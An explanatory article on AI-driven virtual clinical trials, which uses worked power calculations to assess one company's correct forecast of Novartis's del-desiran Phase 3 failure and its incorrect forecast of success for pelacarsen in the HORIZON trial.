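# Virtual clinical trials: AI forecasts of drug trial results and the del-desiran failure

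## Why drug trials fail and what a virtual trial is

A virtual trial is a computer simulation of a clinical trial, in which modelled patients receive a modelled drug or a comparator, usually a placebo. Several companies use these simulations to forecast whether real trials will succeed. In July 2026 one of them, BioinvestGPT of Copenhagen, forecast an insignificant benefit for del-desiran, a Novartis drug for a rare muscular dystrophy. The drug's late-stage trial missed its goal in September. Reuters reported this on 7 October in Deena Beasley's *AI companies run virtual human drug trials* (2026), which the Utah outlet KSL carried as *AI companies run virtual drug trials*. The Greek site Enikos summarised it in *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη «δοκιμάζει» φάρμακα σε εικονικούς ασθενείς* (2026), whose headline credits AI with foreseeing a large study's failure. The summary also says the forecast limited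 the enormous cost, which can't be right, because the trial went ahead anyway and Novartis shares fell 11% on the result.

### What a trial measures

Companies test a new drug in people in three phases. Phase 1 is small and mainly tests safety and dose. In Phase 2, doctors give the drug to patients with the disease to see whether it seems to work and what side effects it has. Phase 3 is the large, expensive comparison that approval depends on. The phases have become a little less distinct because companies increasingly enrol patients in Phase 1 and look for early signs of benefit, as Chancellor (2024) noted in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, a white paper from the data company Citeline.

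A typical Phase 3 trial has two groups, or arms. One gets the drug and the other gets a placebo (an inert copy) or the standard treatment. Researchers assign patients to the arms at random, because patients who would choose a new drug may be sicker, richer or more hopeful than those who wouldn't. With this randomisation, the arms differ systematically only in their treatment. Trials use placebos because patients often improve even without an effective drug. They expect to get better, they see doctors more often, and many of them enrolled when their symptoms were at their worst.

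Before the trial starts, the company names a primary endpoint, the measurement that decides whether the trial succeeds. Otherwise it could measure twenty things and announce only the one that came out well.

In a hypothetical trial of a drug for a muscle-wasting disease, the primary endpoint is the change over a year in a 100-point strength score. Untreated patients lose 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The drug reduces the average loss by 4 points. The company enrols 200 patients, 100 in each arm.

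Even if the drug did nothing, the two arms would rarely have exactly the same average. With these numbers, the gap between the averages has a standard error of 10 × √(2/100), or about 1.4 points. Chance alone would produce a gap of more than 1.96 × 1.4 ≈ 2.8 points, in either direction, only 5% of the time. That is the conventional threshold for statistical significance, so the trial succeeds if the treated patients do at least 2.8 points better on average.

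Power is the probability that the measured gap exceeds that line when the drug works. Here the measured gap will vary around the true value of 4 points, and it will be above 2.8 about 81% of the time. So even if the drug works as well as hoped, the trial has nearly a one in five chance of failing. If the drug saves only 2 points, power drops to 29%.

A statistically insignificant result therefore does not show that a drug doesn't work. A forecast of such a result can come true because the drug is useless, or because it helps a little and the trial was too small to show it. The word "insignificant" is also ambiguous. Beasley wrote that BioinvestGPT had predicted "an insignificant clinical benefit", which might mean a benefit too small for patients to care about. Enikos restated this as a benefit without statistical significance. Those are different forecasts, because even a trivial benefit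 can be statistically significant in a large enough trial.

### How often drugs get through

Chancellor gives success rates for 10,954 programmes between 2014 and 2023, where a programme is one drug in one disease. The table lists these rates with the usual size and length of each phase, which are US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) figures taken from AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. Trials in rare diseases can be much smaller.

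| Stage | Participants | Usual length | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 | several months | 47.3% |
| Phase 2 | up to several hundred | several months to 2 years | 28.0% |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 55.0% |
| Regulator's review | none | | 91.8% |

Multiplying the four shares gives a 6.7% chance that a programme entering Phase 1 ends in approval. Phase 2 has the lowest success rate. *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* summarises an earlier analysis, covering 2006 to 2015, in which this was true in every disease area. That makes sense, since Phase 2 is usually the first serious test of whether the drug helps patients.

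Beasley puts the approval rate higher, at around 12% of drug candidates. The US Congressional Budget Office's *Research and Development in the Pharmaceutical Industry* gives the same figure for the share of drugs entering clinical trials that eventually win FDA approval. So the 12% and 6.7% figures both measure success from the first human test to approval.

Much of the gap between them probably comes from what the analysts count. If a company tries one drug in five diseases and wins approval in one, that is one success in five when counted by programme, but one in one when counted by drug. In *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025) counted each drug once, up to its first approval, and found an average success rate of 14.3% across 18 large companies. They give this method as one reason their figure is higher than most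 recent ones. They also note that multiplying the success rates of each phase misses trials that merge two phases or skip one.

Neither figure applies to a drug that has already reached Phase 3, which on Chancellor's numbers has a 55% chance of getting through the phase and about a 50% chance of approval (0.55 × 0.918). Taking the 12% in the Reuters story as del-desiran's starting odds would make its failure look far more predictable than it was. The 55% may slightly understate how often Phase 3 trials succeed, because it measures whether programmes move on to the regulator. Chancellor names poor market prospects as a leading reason for dropping a drug, so some of the other 45% may have met their primary endpoints and stopped for business reasons.

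Success rates also vary widely by disease. Chancellor's rates from Phase 1 to approval range from 19.1% for blood diseases to 4.5% for respiratory diseases, with autoimmune disease at 9.3%, cardiovascular at 6.0% and neurology at 5.3%. The IQVIA Institute's *Stabilization and improvement seen in multiple key biopharma R&D metrics* reports that Phase 3 success rose in 2024, and Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, found that industry-wide success rates were unchanged in 2025.

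Beasley also wrote that the approval rate "has changed little in decades". Success rates were similar in the 1960s and 2010s, but roughly twice as high in the 1980s. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, pooled published failure rates going back to 1963 and found that on average 89.7% of candidates failed in the 1960s, 79.5% in the 1980s and 90.8% in the 2010s.

These failures are expensive. The industry spends about $140 billion a year on human testing, according to the Reuters story. McKinsey's *Accelerating clinical trials to improve biopharma R&D productivity* put the industry's whole research and development budget at about $247 billion in 2022, so human testing would account for somewhat more than half of it. Clinical development is also slow, taking a median of 10 years in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval*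 (2026).

From 1995 to 2021, private investors put $42.5 billion into more than 1,000 trials of 235 Alzheimer's drug candidates, according to a study cited in Swissinfo's *AI's next pharma challenge* (2026). About 184,000 people took part. About 95% of the candidates never won approval, and 57% of the money went to Phase 3, the stage at which a failure costs most.

So far AI has helped more with the early stages of this process than with the later ones. Roland compared drug programmes at small companies that used AI, mostly to design the molecule, with similar programmes that did not. The AI group had a 75% success rate in Phase 1, well above the other group's, but did no better in Phase 2. Too few of its drugs had gone through Phase 3 to compare. The sample was small, but the results suggest that a well-designed molecule can still act on the wrong target.

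### Ways to fail

The most basic reason a drug trial fails is that the researchers were wrong about the biology. If the protein that the made-up drug blocks has little to do with muscle wasting, the true difference between the arms is zero, and a better trial design can't change that. A wrong dose can produce the same result if too little of the drug reaches the muscle, or if side effects force doctors to lower the dose until it does nothing.

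Drugs that work can also fail in trials. If half of the 200 patients have a form of the disease that the drug doesn't help, the average gap shrinks from 4 points to 2 and power falls from 81% to 29%, even though the other half still get the full benefit. An insensitive endpoint also reduces power. If the strength score varies with the examiner and how well the patient slept, and this raises the standard deviation from 10 points to 15, power is 47%. A high placebo response can narrow the gap too. If patients on placebo exercise more because they are in a trial, they lose less strength, so the drug has less loss to prevent. With a gap of 3 points instead of 4, power is 56%. Finally, if the company enrols too few patients, 100 instead of 200, power is 52%.

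Researchers disagree about which of these causes accounts for the most failures. Filipova and colleagues attributed about 77% of clinical failures to biology, meaning poor efficacy, poor safety or the way the body handles the drug. The rest had commercial, strategic or undisclosed causes. Several of them work for organisations that promote or develop alternatives to animal testing, which they disclose, and they registered their method in advance. The weak point is the biological category, which counts any drug that fails to show efficacy, including the made-up drug that worked but was tested in a trial half the proper size.

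A critic, Groenen, wrote a letter offering other interpretations of the figures. The reply, *Six decades of evidence*, says the evidence he cites does not show that efficacy failures come mainly from decisions about how to develop the drug. That may be so, but the label "lack of efficacy" doesn't show whether those decisions caused a given failure. The cause matters for virtual trials because a simulation can only catch the kinds of failure that somebody has built into it. For example, a perfect model of muscle biology would still miss a failure caused by a badly chosen strength score.

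### A virtual trial in five steps

For the made-up drug, a virtual trial would go like this:

1. Draw virtual patients who meet the entry criteria. Each has an age, a starting strength score and perhaps a genetic variant, and the group as a whole resembles the people whom the real trial would enrol.
2. Model the disease untreated. One virtual patient, aged 45, would lose 12 points over the year. Another would lose 3. Across the group the losses average 10 points, with the same scatter as in real patients.
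3. Model the drug's effect. If the drug saves 4 points, the 45-year-old loses 8.
4. Simulate both arms many times. The computer splits 200 virtual patients at random between drug and placebo, runs the year and compares the arms, then starts again with 200 new patients.
5. Count how often the endpoint is met. Out of 1,000 simulated trials, about 810 will show a significant benefit, so the forecast is an 81% chance of success.

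A computer can also simulate the same virtual patient on both the drug and the placebo, which no real trial can do, and compare the results directly. This is a good way to study a drug, but it forecasts trials poorly because it removes the chance differences between the drug and placebo groups that make some real trials fail.

The forecast depends almost entirely on the drug effect assumed in the third step. If the modeller thinks that the drug saves only 2 points, the same procedure gives about 290 successes in 1,000, and the forecast changes to failure. If she thinks it equally likely that the drug saves 4 points or does nothing, the chance of success is about 42%. Running 100,000 simulated trials would make these percentages more precise, but it would not make the assumed effect more accurate. The real trial is needed because nobody knows the effect yet. A model of an Alzheimer's drug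 also has to assume why people develop the disease. Thomas Clozel, who runs the AI biology company Owkin, told Swissinfo that scientists still have little idea what causes it.

The appeal of virtual trials is their speed. Some AI simulations take a month or less, KSL reported, while human trials take years. Drug companies are "dipping their toes" into the method, as McKinsey partner Alex Devereson put it, partly to judge drug candidates before committing money to them.

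AI is used in four ways. One is biological simulation, which computes a drug's effect through explicit steps, from the gene or protein it acts on to the symptom the trial measures. BioinvestGPT says its platform uses DNA sequencing to simulate a body that fits the trial's entry criteria, then tests a model of the drug on it.

Some simulations estimate a drug's effect from records of how patients fared on earlier treatments. Beasley reported that QuantHealth, a company based in Tel Aviv, uses such records to simulate how individual patients would respond to a drug.

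Researchers can predict a trial's result from its written description, without virtual patients. They train a model on past trials and their results, and the model then estimates a new trial's probability of success from details such as the drug, the disease, the endpoint and the number of participants.

A digital twin is a model's prediction of how one real participant would fare, usually on placebo. Researchers use digital twins in human trials, where the twins can make the comparison between drug and placebo more precise or allow a smaller placebo arm.

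## Del-desiran: the failure that was forecast

Del-desiran is an RNA-based treatment for myotonic dystrophy type 1, an inherited disease that affects about one person in 8,000, according to the review *RNA Therapeutics Targeting Skeletal Muscle*. Its hallmark is myotonia, in which muscles contract normally but are slow to relax. Someone who grips a door handle may need several seconds to let go. Patients also grow weaker over the years, and many develop early cataracts, breathing trouble or abnormal heart rhythms, which are a major cause of death. The disease has no approved treatment.

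BioinvestGPT's stated method of forecasting trials is to simulate biology, so judging its forecast requires some knowledge of what the drug does inside a muscle cell.

### From a DNA repeat to a stiff hand

The disease starts in a gene called DMPK, where three letters of DNA, CTG, repeat far too many times. One faulty copy, from either parent, is enough to cause the disease. The damage comes from the gene's messenger RNA, the working copy a cell uses to make the protein. The protein itself is not the problem, because the repeat lies outside the part of the gene that codes for it. The RNA also contains the long repeat, which folds into hairpins that trap a family of proteins called muscleblind-like, or MBNL.

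Cells need MBNL proteins for splicing, the cutting and joining that turns raw RNA into a usable message. A cell with much of its MBNL trapped makes thousands of splicing errors. *Modified Polycyclic Compounds Rescue Mis-splicing in Myotonic Dystrophy Type 1 Disease Models* links some of these errors to particular symptoms. Errors in CLCN1, the gene for a channel that helps a muscle relax after it contracts, cause myotonia. Errors in two other genes contribute to heart conduction defects and insulin resistance.

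The obvious treatment is to destroy the toxic RNA. An earlier drug, baliforsen, aimed to do this and patients tolerated it well, but too little of it got into their muscles. Avidity Biosciences, a San Diego company, designed del-desiran to get around that problem by joining an antibody to a small interfering RNA (siRNA). The antibody binds to the transferrin receptor, a protein on the cell surface that normally brings in iron. When a muscle cell draws the receptor inside, the antibody and siRNA go with it. The siRNA is a short piece of RNA that matches the DMPK message and causes the cell's own machinery to cut that message up.

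If the drug works as intended, toxic RNA levels fall, MBNL is freed, splicing recovers, the muscle regains its channels, and the hand opens faster. With so many steps, a drug can succeed at the early ones and still make no difference to the hand.

### MARINA: 38 patients and a muddled dose response

Avidity first tried the drug in MARINA, a combined Phase 1 and 2 trial. Nicholas Johnson of Virginia Commonwealth University and colleagues published the results in the New England Journal of Medicine as *An Antibody-Oligonucleotide Conjugate for Myotonic Dystrophy Type 1* (2026). They randomly assigned patients to placebo or one of three doses, and neither patients nor doctors knew who got which. The trial mainly tested safety, but the researchers also took muscle samples to see how far along the chain the drug got. The table combines their results with muscle concentrations from NeurologyLive's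 *AOC Del-desiran Demonstrates Target Engagement in Phase 1/2 MARINA Trial* (2026).

| Group | Patients | siRNA in muscle (nmol/L) | Change in DMPK RNA | Change in splicing-error score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 10 | | +0.9% | −7% |
| 1 mg/kg, one dose | 6 | 0.16 | −46% | −3% |
| 2 mg/kg, three doses | 9 | 0.45 | −44% | −17% |
| 4 mg/kg, three doses | 13 | 1.43 | −37% | −16% |

Del-desiran's siRNA reached muscle, which baliforsen had largely failed to do, and DMPK RNA fell by more than a third at every dose.

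The other results are harder to interpret. Patients on the highest dose had about nine times as much siRNA in their muscles as those on the lowest, yet their DMPK RNA fell less. The lowest dose produced the biggest drop in RNA but the smallest improvement in splicing, smaller than on placebo. Timing may explain some of this mismatch, since the researchers assessed splicing at 43 days in the low-dose group and at 92 days in the other two. Some of it must be noise, because each group had only six to thirteen people. And because the placebo group's score improved by 7%, the drug's contribution at the higher doses was probably closer to 10 percentage points than to 17.

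MARINA also tested what patients could do. Patients on the two higher doses opened their hands faster and had stronger muscles than those on placebo. After about six months, the combined strength score had risen by 3.84 points in the 4 mg group and fallen by 1.01 points in the placebo group. Patients on 4 mg also reported that daily activities had become easier, while those on placebo reported that they had become harder. Results on the walking tests were mixed.

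One patient on the highest dose lost memory and some vision within a day of an infusion, and a scan pointed to a stroke on both sides of the brain. The investigators judged that the drug had caused it. The FDA restricted enrolment in September 2022 and lifted the restriction in October 2024.

These results raised hopes because the disease had a known cause, the drug attacked that cause, and the patients seemed to get better. When Avidity announced the Phase 3 trial, its chief executive, Sarah Boyce, said she was pleased it would use the same measures on which the drug had shown "consistent and durable improvements", as NeurologyLive reported.

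Small trials like MARINA can exaggerate a drug's benefit. Suppose the true benefit on some measure is a modest 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move the average patient from the middle of the placebo group to about the 62nd percentile. A comparison of 13 treated patients with 10 on placebo would find a significant benefit only about one time in ten. The difference would have to exceed 0.8 standard deviations to be significant, so any significant benefit would appear nearly three times as large as the real one, or more. Results that fall short of significance can also be exaggerated, though less so, if a company looks at several measures and carries the best-looking ones into Phase 3. Practical Neurology noted that MARINA was too small to evaluate whether the drug helped patients.

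Citeline's *Avidity’s Phase I/II Success In Myotonic Dystrophy Obscured By Caveats* reported that analysts had criticised the unclear dose data while Avidity was still planning the pivotal trial.

### HARBOR

The Phase 3 trial, HARBOR, enrolled 159 people aged 16 to 65, according to the ClinicalTrials.Veeva registry entry, *Global Study of Del-desiran for the Treatment of DM1 (HARBOR)*. All had at least 100 CTG repeats and could walk ten metres unaided. They had to stop any medicine for myotonia before the trial began so that it wouldn't mask del-desiran's effect.

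Half the participants were to get del-desiran and half a placebo. Avidity Biosciences (2025) listed the dose as 4 mg per kilogram every eight weeks, the highest tested in MARINA. Each participant was to have seven infusions, the last at week 48, and a final assessment at week 54.

The primary endpoint was video hand opening time, or vHOT. The participant makes a fist and then opens the hand as fast as possible, and reviewers time the opening from video. The key secondary endpoints were grip strength, a total score for muscle strength, a questionnaire about daily activities, and the time to walk or run ten metres. A design poster from Avidity Biosciences (2024) put the primary analysis at week 30, but when the result came out, GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, described the endpoint as running through week 54. A later endpoint gives a slow-acting drug more time to work, so an early cut-off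 can't explain the failure.

On 8 September 2026, Novartis (2026) announced that del-desiran had not significantly improved vHOT compared with placebo. Safety was in line with earlier studies. The company said it had seen "evidence of clinical activity" in secondary endpoints and exploratory analyses, and that it would study the full data before deciding what to do with the drug.

NeurologyLive's *Del-Desiran Fails to Meet Primary Endpoint in Phase 3 HARBOR Trial* (2026) points out that Novartis gave no numbers for any of this. Without them, the phrase about clinical activity means very little. If the drug did nothing and the four key secondary endpoints varied independently, the chance that at least one would favour the drug would be 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%, and the chance that at least one would look statistically significant in its favour would be about 10%. In practice the measures overlap,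 since people with a strong grip tend to be strong elsewhere, and that lowers both figures somewhat. But exploratory analyses raise the chance of a favourable result, because a company can run as many of them as it likes. Novartis may well have seen a real effect, but readers can't tell from its statement whether it did.

The failure was expensive for Novartis, which had acquired del-desiran and two other drugs in its $12 billion purchase of Avidity, completed on 27 February. In July, Novartis's chief executive, Vas Narasimhan, was still projecting peak sales of "$5 billion-plus" a year. The company's market value fell by about $32 billion on the day of the result, according to Satija, Graham and Kaesebier in *Novartis twin drug trial setbacks pile pressure on pipeline, CEO*.

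That is far more than Novartis had paid for Avidity, so investors were marking down more than one drug. Novartis had also just reported the failure of its heart drug pelacarsen and paused eight trials of a cell therapy after three patients died. James Eugene, an analyst at one of Novartis's shareholders, told Reuters that del-desiran "should have been a 'must win'" and that the result would reduce confidence in how the company picks its acquisitions.

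### The forecast made in July

BioinvestGPT had reached its own verdict on del-desiran two months earlier. Bragi and Idonae Lovetrue, a married couple, founded the company in 2024. In 2015 they had launched Demiurge Technologies in Switzerland to develop new kinds of neural networks and computer chips modelled on the brain. Kyora reported in *Swiss start-up with Chinese founders raises $9.5 million* that Demiurge raised that sum within six months and that both founders go by pseudonyms. He listed a master's degree from Carnegie Mellon for Bragi and one in innovation management from Brown for Idonae, and mentioned no background in medicine or drug development. The founders' record gives no independent reason to trust a model of muscle disease, though outsiders do sometimes see what a field has missed.

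The timing supports BioinvestGPT's claim that it forecast the result in advance. It shared its analyses with Reuters in July, so the claim does not rest on its word alone. A leak is also very unlikely. Avidity announced on 28 July 2025 that HARBOR had finished enrolling, so the last participants would have reached week 54 around the beginning of August 2026, either after BioinvestGPT made its forecast or only days before.

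The forecast came too late to change much. By July, nearly every infusion in the trial was over and Novartis had owned Avidity for months. A drugmaker that believed the forecast could have saved almost nothing on HARBOR, though an investor could still have sold the shares.

Beasley says only that the company reached its answer by using its platform to simulate a suitable body from DNA sequencing, then test a model of the drug on it.

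For HARBOR, the first of these steps is easy to picture up to a point, since the entry criteria call for at least 100 CTG repeats and sequencing can measure repeats. But the repeat is unstable and tends to grow over a person's life, and its length in muscle can be very different from its length in blood, where doctors usually measure it. Two people with similar blood tests can have quite different hand symptoms. So a model that starts from DNA also needs a rule for predicting the state of the muscle from the genome, and another for predicting from the muscle how many seconds a hand takes to open. Beasley's story does not describe either rule.

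It also leaves out whose DNA the company used, how many virtual patients it simulated and what it assumed about the drug. The last omission is the most serious, because the assumed drug effect would almost entirely determine the forecast, as it did in the previous section's made-up trial. BioinvestGPT might have started from MARINA's figures, worked out the siRNA's effect from its sequence, or set the effect by judgement. These would be very different achievements, but each could lead to the same one-line prediction.

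The story also doesn't give a probability. A forecaster who was 55% sure of failure and one who was 99% sure could both have predicted "insignificant clinical benefit".

### What HARBOR could and couldn't detect

The forecast was right if BioinvestGPT's "insignificant" meant only that HARBOR would miss its statistical threshold. If the word meant that the drug does nothing, or too little to matter to patients, then whether the forecast was right depends on how small an effect the trial could detect.

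With 159 participants split evenly, one arm has 80 people and the other 79. The gap between the two averages has a standard error of √(1/80 + 1/79), or about 0.159 standard deviations. The measured gap is significant if it exceeds 1.96 × 0.159 ≈ 0.31 standard deviations. The table shows how often the trial would reach significance for different true effects, assuming a simple comparison of averages and that everyone completes the trial.

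| True effect (standard deviations) | Chance of a significant benefit | Chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| 0.2 | 24% | 76% |
| 0.3 | 47% | 53% |
| 0.4 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% |

If hand opening times in these patients had a standard deviation of 6 seconds (an invented figure), a drug that made hands open 3 seconds faster on average would succeed in the trial 88% of the time. A drug that made them open 1.8 seconds faster would fail slightly more often than it succeeded. Yet 1.8 seconds could still matter to someone who has to let go of a steering wheel or a hot pan.

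So HARBOR was likely to detect a large effect but had only about an even chance of detecting a modest one. Suppose that before the trial the true effect was equally likely to be 0, 0.3 (modest) or 0.5 (large) standard deviations. After a miss, the chance that the drug does nothing rises from 33% to 60%, the chance of a modest effect stays at about 33%, and the chance of a large one drops to 7%. The result is therefore strong evidence against the large effect Novartis expected when it bought the drug, but almost no evidence against a modest one.

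This matters because BioinvestGPT announced only that the trial would fail, which is consistent with different predictions about the drug's effect. If its model predicted no effect and the real effect was 0.3 standard deviations, the model was wrong about the biology and the company got credit anyway. If its model predicted an effect of 0.3, the forecast should have been about a 53% chance of failure, and it could easily have been wrong with a different sample of patients.

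The most useful result Novartis could release would be the measured difference in vHOT with its confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. An interval centred on zero would support the view that the drug does little for myotonia. If the interval mostly showed benefit and just crossed zero, that would suggest the trial was too small.

### Did the forecast come with a reason?

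Bragi Lovetrue told Beasley that the company can identify what makes a drug safe and effective, and often what makes one fail. A correct reason would be much better evidence for the method than a correct verdict, because there are only two possible verdicts but many possible reasons. Beasley's story does not include a reason for the del-desiran forecast, but the detailed analyses that BioinvestGPT gave to Reuters may contain one.

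There are several reasons it could have given, and they make different predictions about the HARBOR data.

The drug may remove too little of the toxic RNA. In MARINA, more than half of the DMPK RNA remained after treatment, which may be enough to keep most of the MBNL trapped. If so, the drug should do poorly on every measure, including strength and walking, and the clinical activity that Novartis mentioned should look weaker once the company publishes the full data.

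Or the splicing may recover but the muscle may not. Corrected RNA can't quickly restore muscle lost over thirty years of disease, so younger or less affected participants should benefit most. A simulation based on DNA ought to be good at predicting who will benefit, since it starts from differences between individual patients. If BioinvestGPT had listed in July which participants would respond, anyone with the trial data could check the list.

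A third possibility is that the problem was how the trial measured hand opening. Novartis itself describes the measure, vHOT, as novel, and BioPharm International observed that nobody had addressed how the choice of endpoint might have affected the result. If hand opening varies a lot from day to day or with room temperature, that variation could hide a real benefit on vHOT that still showed up in grip strength. This would fit Novartis's account of the secondary endpoints. It would also make the result weaker evidence for BioinvestGPT, because a forecast that the drug wouldn't help patients would have come true through a fault in the measurement.

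Investors seem to have leaned towards a biological explanation. Satija and colleagues reported that shares in Dyne Therapeutics, which is also developing drugs for muscular dystrophy, fell 27% in early trading on the day of the announcement. A badly chosen endpoint in another company's trial would hardly justify a drop that large. However, traders had no more data than anyone else that morning.

### What other people expected

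KSL says people expected del-desiran to be a winner, and cites Narasimhan's sales projection. But that projection was an estimate of what the drug would earn if it worked, and Narasimhan had just bought the drug. Barclays analysts were more cautious, estimating peak sales of $3.1 billion and a 60% chance of success.

That is barely above the 55% of Phase 3 programmes that go on to the regulator in Chancellor's figures. Barclays may have meant the chance of reaching the market, which is harder than meeting the primary endpoint. In that case, its analysts were somewhat more hopeful about the trial itself. Either way, they didn't think success was assured. The early doubts about MARINA were public too. A sceptical reader could have predicted failure from the flat dose response, the tiny groups and the new endpoint, without simulating any patients.

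BioinvestGPT's forecast went against the prevailing view and was made public before the result was known. But if the Barclays estimate was about right, a simple guess that del-desiran would fail had a 40% chance of being correct.

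## Pelacarsen: the forecast that was wrong

On 4 September 2026, four days before the del-desiran result, Novartis (2026) announced that another of its drugs, pelacarsen, had not reduced heart attacks, strokes and related events in a trial called Lp(a)HORIZON. BioinvestGPT had forecast success. Pelacarsen lowers lipoprotein(a), a cholesterol-carrying particle in the blood.

This wrong forecast is easier to learn from than the del-desiran forecast because the investigators have published the trial's numbers and the reasoning behind the drug is short enough to work through by hand.

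### An inherited particle

Lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), is a particle similar to LDL, the carrier of "bad" cholesterol, but with an extra protein attached. The liver makes this protein, called apolipoprotein(a) or apo(a), from a gene named LPA. About one person in five has a high Lp(a) level. Diet and exercise barely change the level because, according to Novartis, genes account for roughly 90% of it.

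Lp(a) may harm arteries in more than one way. Gogan, Ardelean and colleagues (2026), in *Lipoprotein(a) After Myocardial Infarction*, judged the evidence strongest for its role in plaque, the fatty deposits in artery walls. People with more Lp(a) tend to have plaque that grows faster and looks more likely to rupture. Lp(a) also carries oxidised fats that may inflame the artery wall. Apo(a) resembles a protein that the body uses to dissolve clots, so it might interfere with clot breakdown, though the evidence for this is weaker.

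People with high Lp(a) have more heart attacks, but that alone doesn't show that Lp(a) causes them. Genetic studies seemed to settle the matter using Mendelian randomisation. Each person inherits a random selection of their parents' gene variants, so variants that raise Lp(a) divide the population a little like the arms of a trial. Heart disease can't change a person's genes, and wealth and diet are mostly unrelated to which LPA variants someone inherits. So if carriers of the variants that raise Lp(a) have more heart attacks, Lp(a) is probably a cause.

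People who inherit higher Lp(a) do have more coronary heart disease. Burgess, Ference and colleagues (2018), in *Association of LPA Variants With Risk of Coronary Disease*, estimated that each 10 mg/dL of genetically lower Lp(a) is associated with a 5.8% lower risk. But this natural experiment compares people whose levels have differed since birth, so it can't show what happens when a drug lowers the level at age 60.

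Pelacarsen is an antisense drug, a short single strand of modified genetic material that binds to the messenger RNA from the LPA gene. Enzymes in the cell then destroy the RNA, so the liver makes less apo(a). A sugar tag steers the drug into liver cells, which made it 15 to 30 times as potent as an earlier version without the tag, according to *Lp(a)-Lowering Agents in Development*. Del-desiran also works by destroying one gene's messenger RNA, but it targets muscle, which is much harder to reach than the liver.

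### What HORIZON found

The investigators randomly assigned 8,350 people in 42 countries to a monthly injection of 80 mg of pelacarsen or a placebo, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Lp(a) HORIZON Shows Pelacarsen Lowers Lp(a) 78% But Not Cardiovascular Events*. Participants were 18 to 80 years old, had an Lp(a) level of at least 70 mg/dL, and had already had a heart attack, a stroke caused by a clot, or symptoms from narrowed arteries, usually in the legs. Most were already getting good care, as 78% took high-intensity statins, the standard cholesterol drugs, and the participants' median LDL cholesterol was low, at 64.6 mg/dL.

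The primary endpoint combined death from cardiovascular disease, non-fatal heart attack, non-fatal stroke and an urgent procedure to reopen a coronary artery. HORIZON's designers planned to end the trial once 993 participants had had one of these events, rather than on a fixed date (Moreira, Peres Filho and colleagues, 2026, *Five Trials, Five Different Questions*). The median follow-up was 4.7 years.

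| | Pelacarsen | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Median Lp(a) after 12 months (nmol/L) | 64.4 | 233.4 |
| Participants with a primary event | 511 of 4,157 (12.3%) | 503 of 4,165 (12.1%) |
| Deaths from any cause | 5.7% | 5.9% |
| Stopped the injections early | 35.1% | 18.3% |
| Confirmed anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) | 19 people | none |

The hazard ratio, which compares the rate of events in the two arms, was 1.02, where 1 means no difference. The confidence interval ran from 0.90 to 1.15, so the data are consistent with anything from a 10% reduction in risk to a 15% increase. People who started with at least 90 mg/dL did no better, with a ratio of 1.00. Steven Nissen of the Cleveland Clinic, the trial's senior author, said there was "not even a trend", according to pharmaphorum's *Novartis' pelacarsen fail raises questions for other drugs* (2026).

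HARBOR, with 159 participants, could easily have missed a modest benefit from del-desiran. HORIZON was over fifty times as large, and its result rules out all but a small benefit in patients like these over about five years. A forecast that pelacarsen would succeed was therefore wrong about the drug's effect as well as about whether the result would be statistically significant.

### From a dose to a heart attack

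A mechanistic model of pelacarsen has to predict how many heart attacks and strokes patients will have at a given dose. Beasley gives no figures from BioinvestGPT's model, so the calculation below uses a simple version of such a model. Except for the link between Lp(a) and risk, its inputs all come from HORIZON's own measurements, which no forecaster had in July.

1. Dose to Lp(a). In a Phase 2 trial of 286 patients, Lp(a) fell by 35% on the lowest dose and 80% on the highest, according to *Current Management and Future Perspectives in the Treatment of Lp(a)*. HORIZON used the equivalent of the highest dose, and Lp(a) fell by 78.4%.
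2. Lp(a) in the right units. After a year the two arms differed by 233.4 − 64.4 = 169 nmol/L. The genetic estimate is in mg/dL, and HORIZON's designers treated 70 mg/dL as about 149 nmol/L. At that rate the drug lowered Lp(a) by about 79 mg/dL.
3. Lp(a) to yearly risk. If every 10 mg/dL multiplies risk by 0.942, then 79 mg/dL multiplies it by 0.942^7.9, or 0.62. That is a 38% reduction. Participants on placebo had a risk of about 2.7% a year, so those on pelacarsen should have had about 1.7%.
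4. Yearly risk to events. Over 4.7 years, that lower risk gives events in 7.7% of the pelacarsen arm, or 321 people. At the placebo rate the figure would be 502.

The model predicts 181 fewer people with an event. In fact 511 people on pelacarsen had one.

The dose step worked well. The Phase 2 trial had measured how much the drug lowers Lp(a), and the drug had the same effect in a trial almost thirty times the size. The third step lacked such support because nobody had run a large trial to test whether lowering Lp(a) prevents heart attacks. The next table shows how the forecast changes with that step's figure. The last column gives the chance of a statistically significant benefit once 993 people have had events, when the standard error of the log hazard ratio is about 2/√993, or 0.063.

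| Fall in risk per 10 mg/dL | Predicted fall in risk | People with events on pelacarsen | Chance of a significant benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8% (genetic estimate) | 38% | 321 | over 99% |
| 2.9% (half) | 21% | 402 | 96% |
| 1.5% (a quarter) | 11% | 449 | 46% |
| 0 | 0 | 502 | 2.5% |

(HORIZON split its 5% threshold between all participants and those above 90 mg/dL, so the real chances were slightly lower.)

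Halving the assumed effect of Lp(a) nearly halves the benefit, from 181 people spared an event to 100. That is a large difference for a company deciding what the drug is worth. But it hardly changes the forecast of the trial's result, because HORIZON was big enough to detect even the smaller benefit. A modeller could have overstated the effect of Lp(a) by a factor of two and still have been right to predict success.

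The model had to be much further off to get the verdict wrong. The most favourable end of HORIZON's confidence interval, a 10% reduction, equals about 1.3% per 10 mg/dL. The genetic estimate was therefore more than four times too high for a drug's effect in these patients over about five years.

The patients who stopped their injections probably don't account for the gap. If the 35% who stopped got only half the planned treatment on average, the average fall in Lp(a) would shrink from 79 to about 65 mg/dL, and the predicted reduction in risk from 38% to 32%. HORIZON would easily have detected a 32% reduction.

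### "We got the mechanism wrong"

Bragi Lovetrue of BioinvestGPT told Beasley that a later analysis showed "we got the mechanism wrong". The model had not accounted for inherited variation in the size of the lipoprotein.

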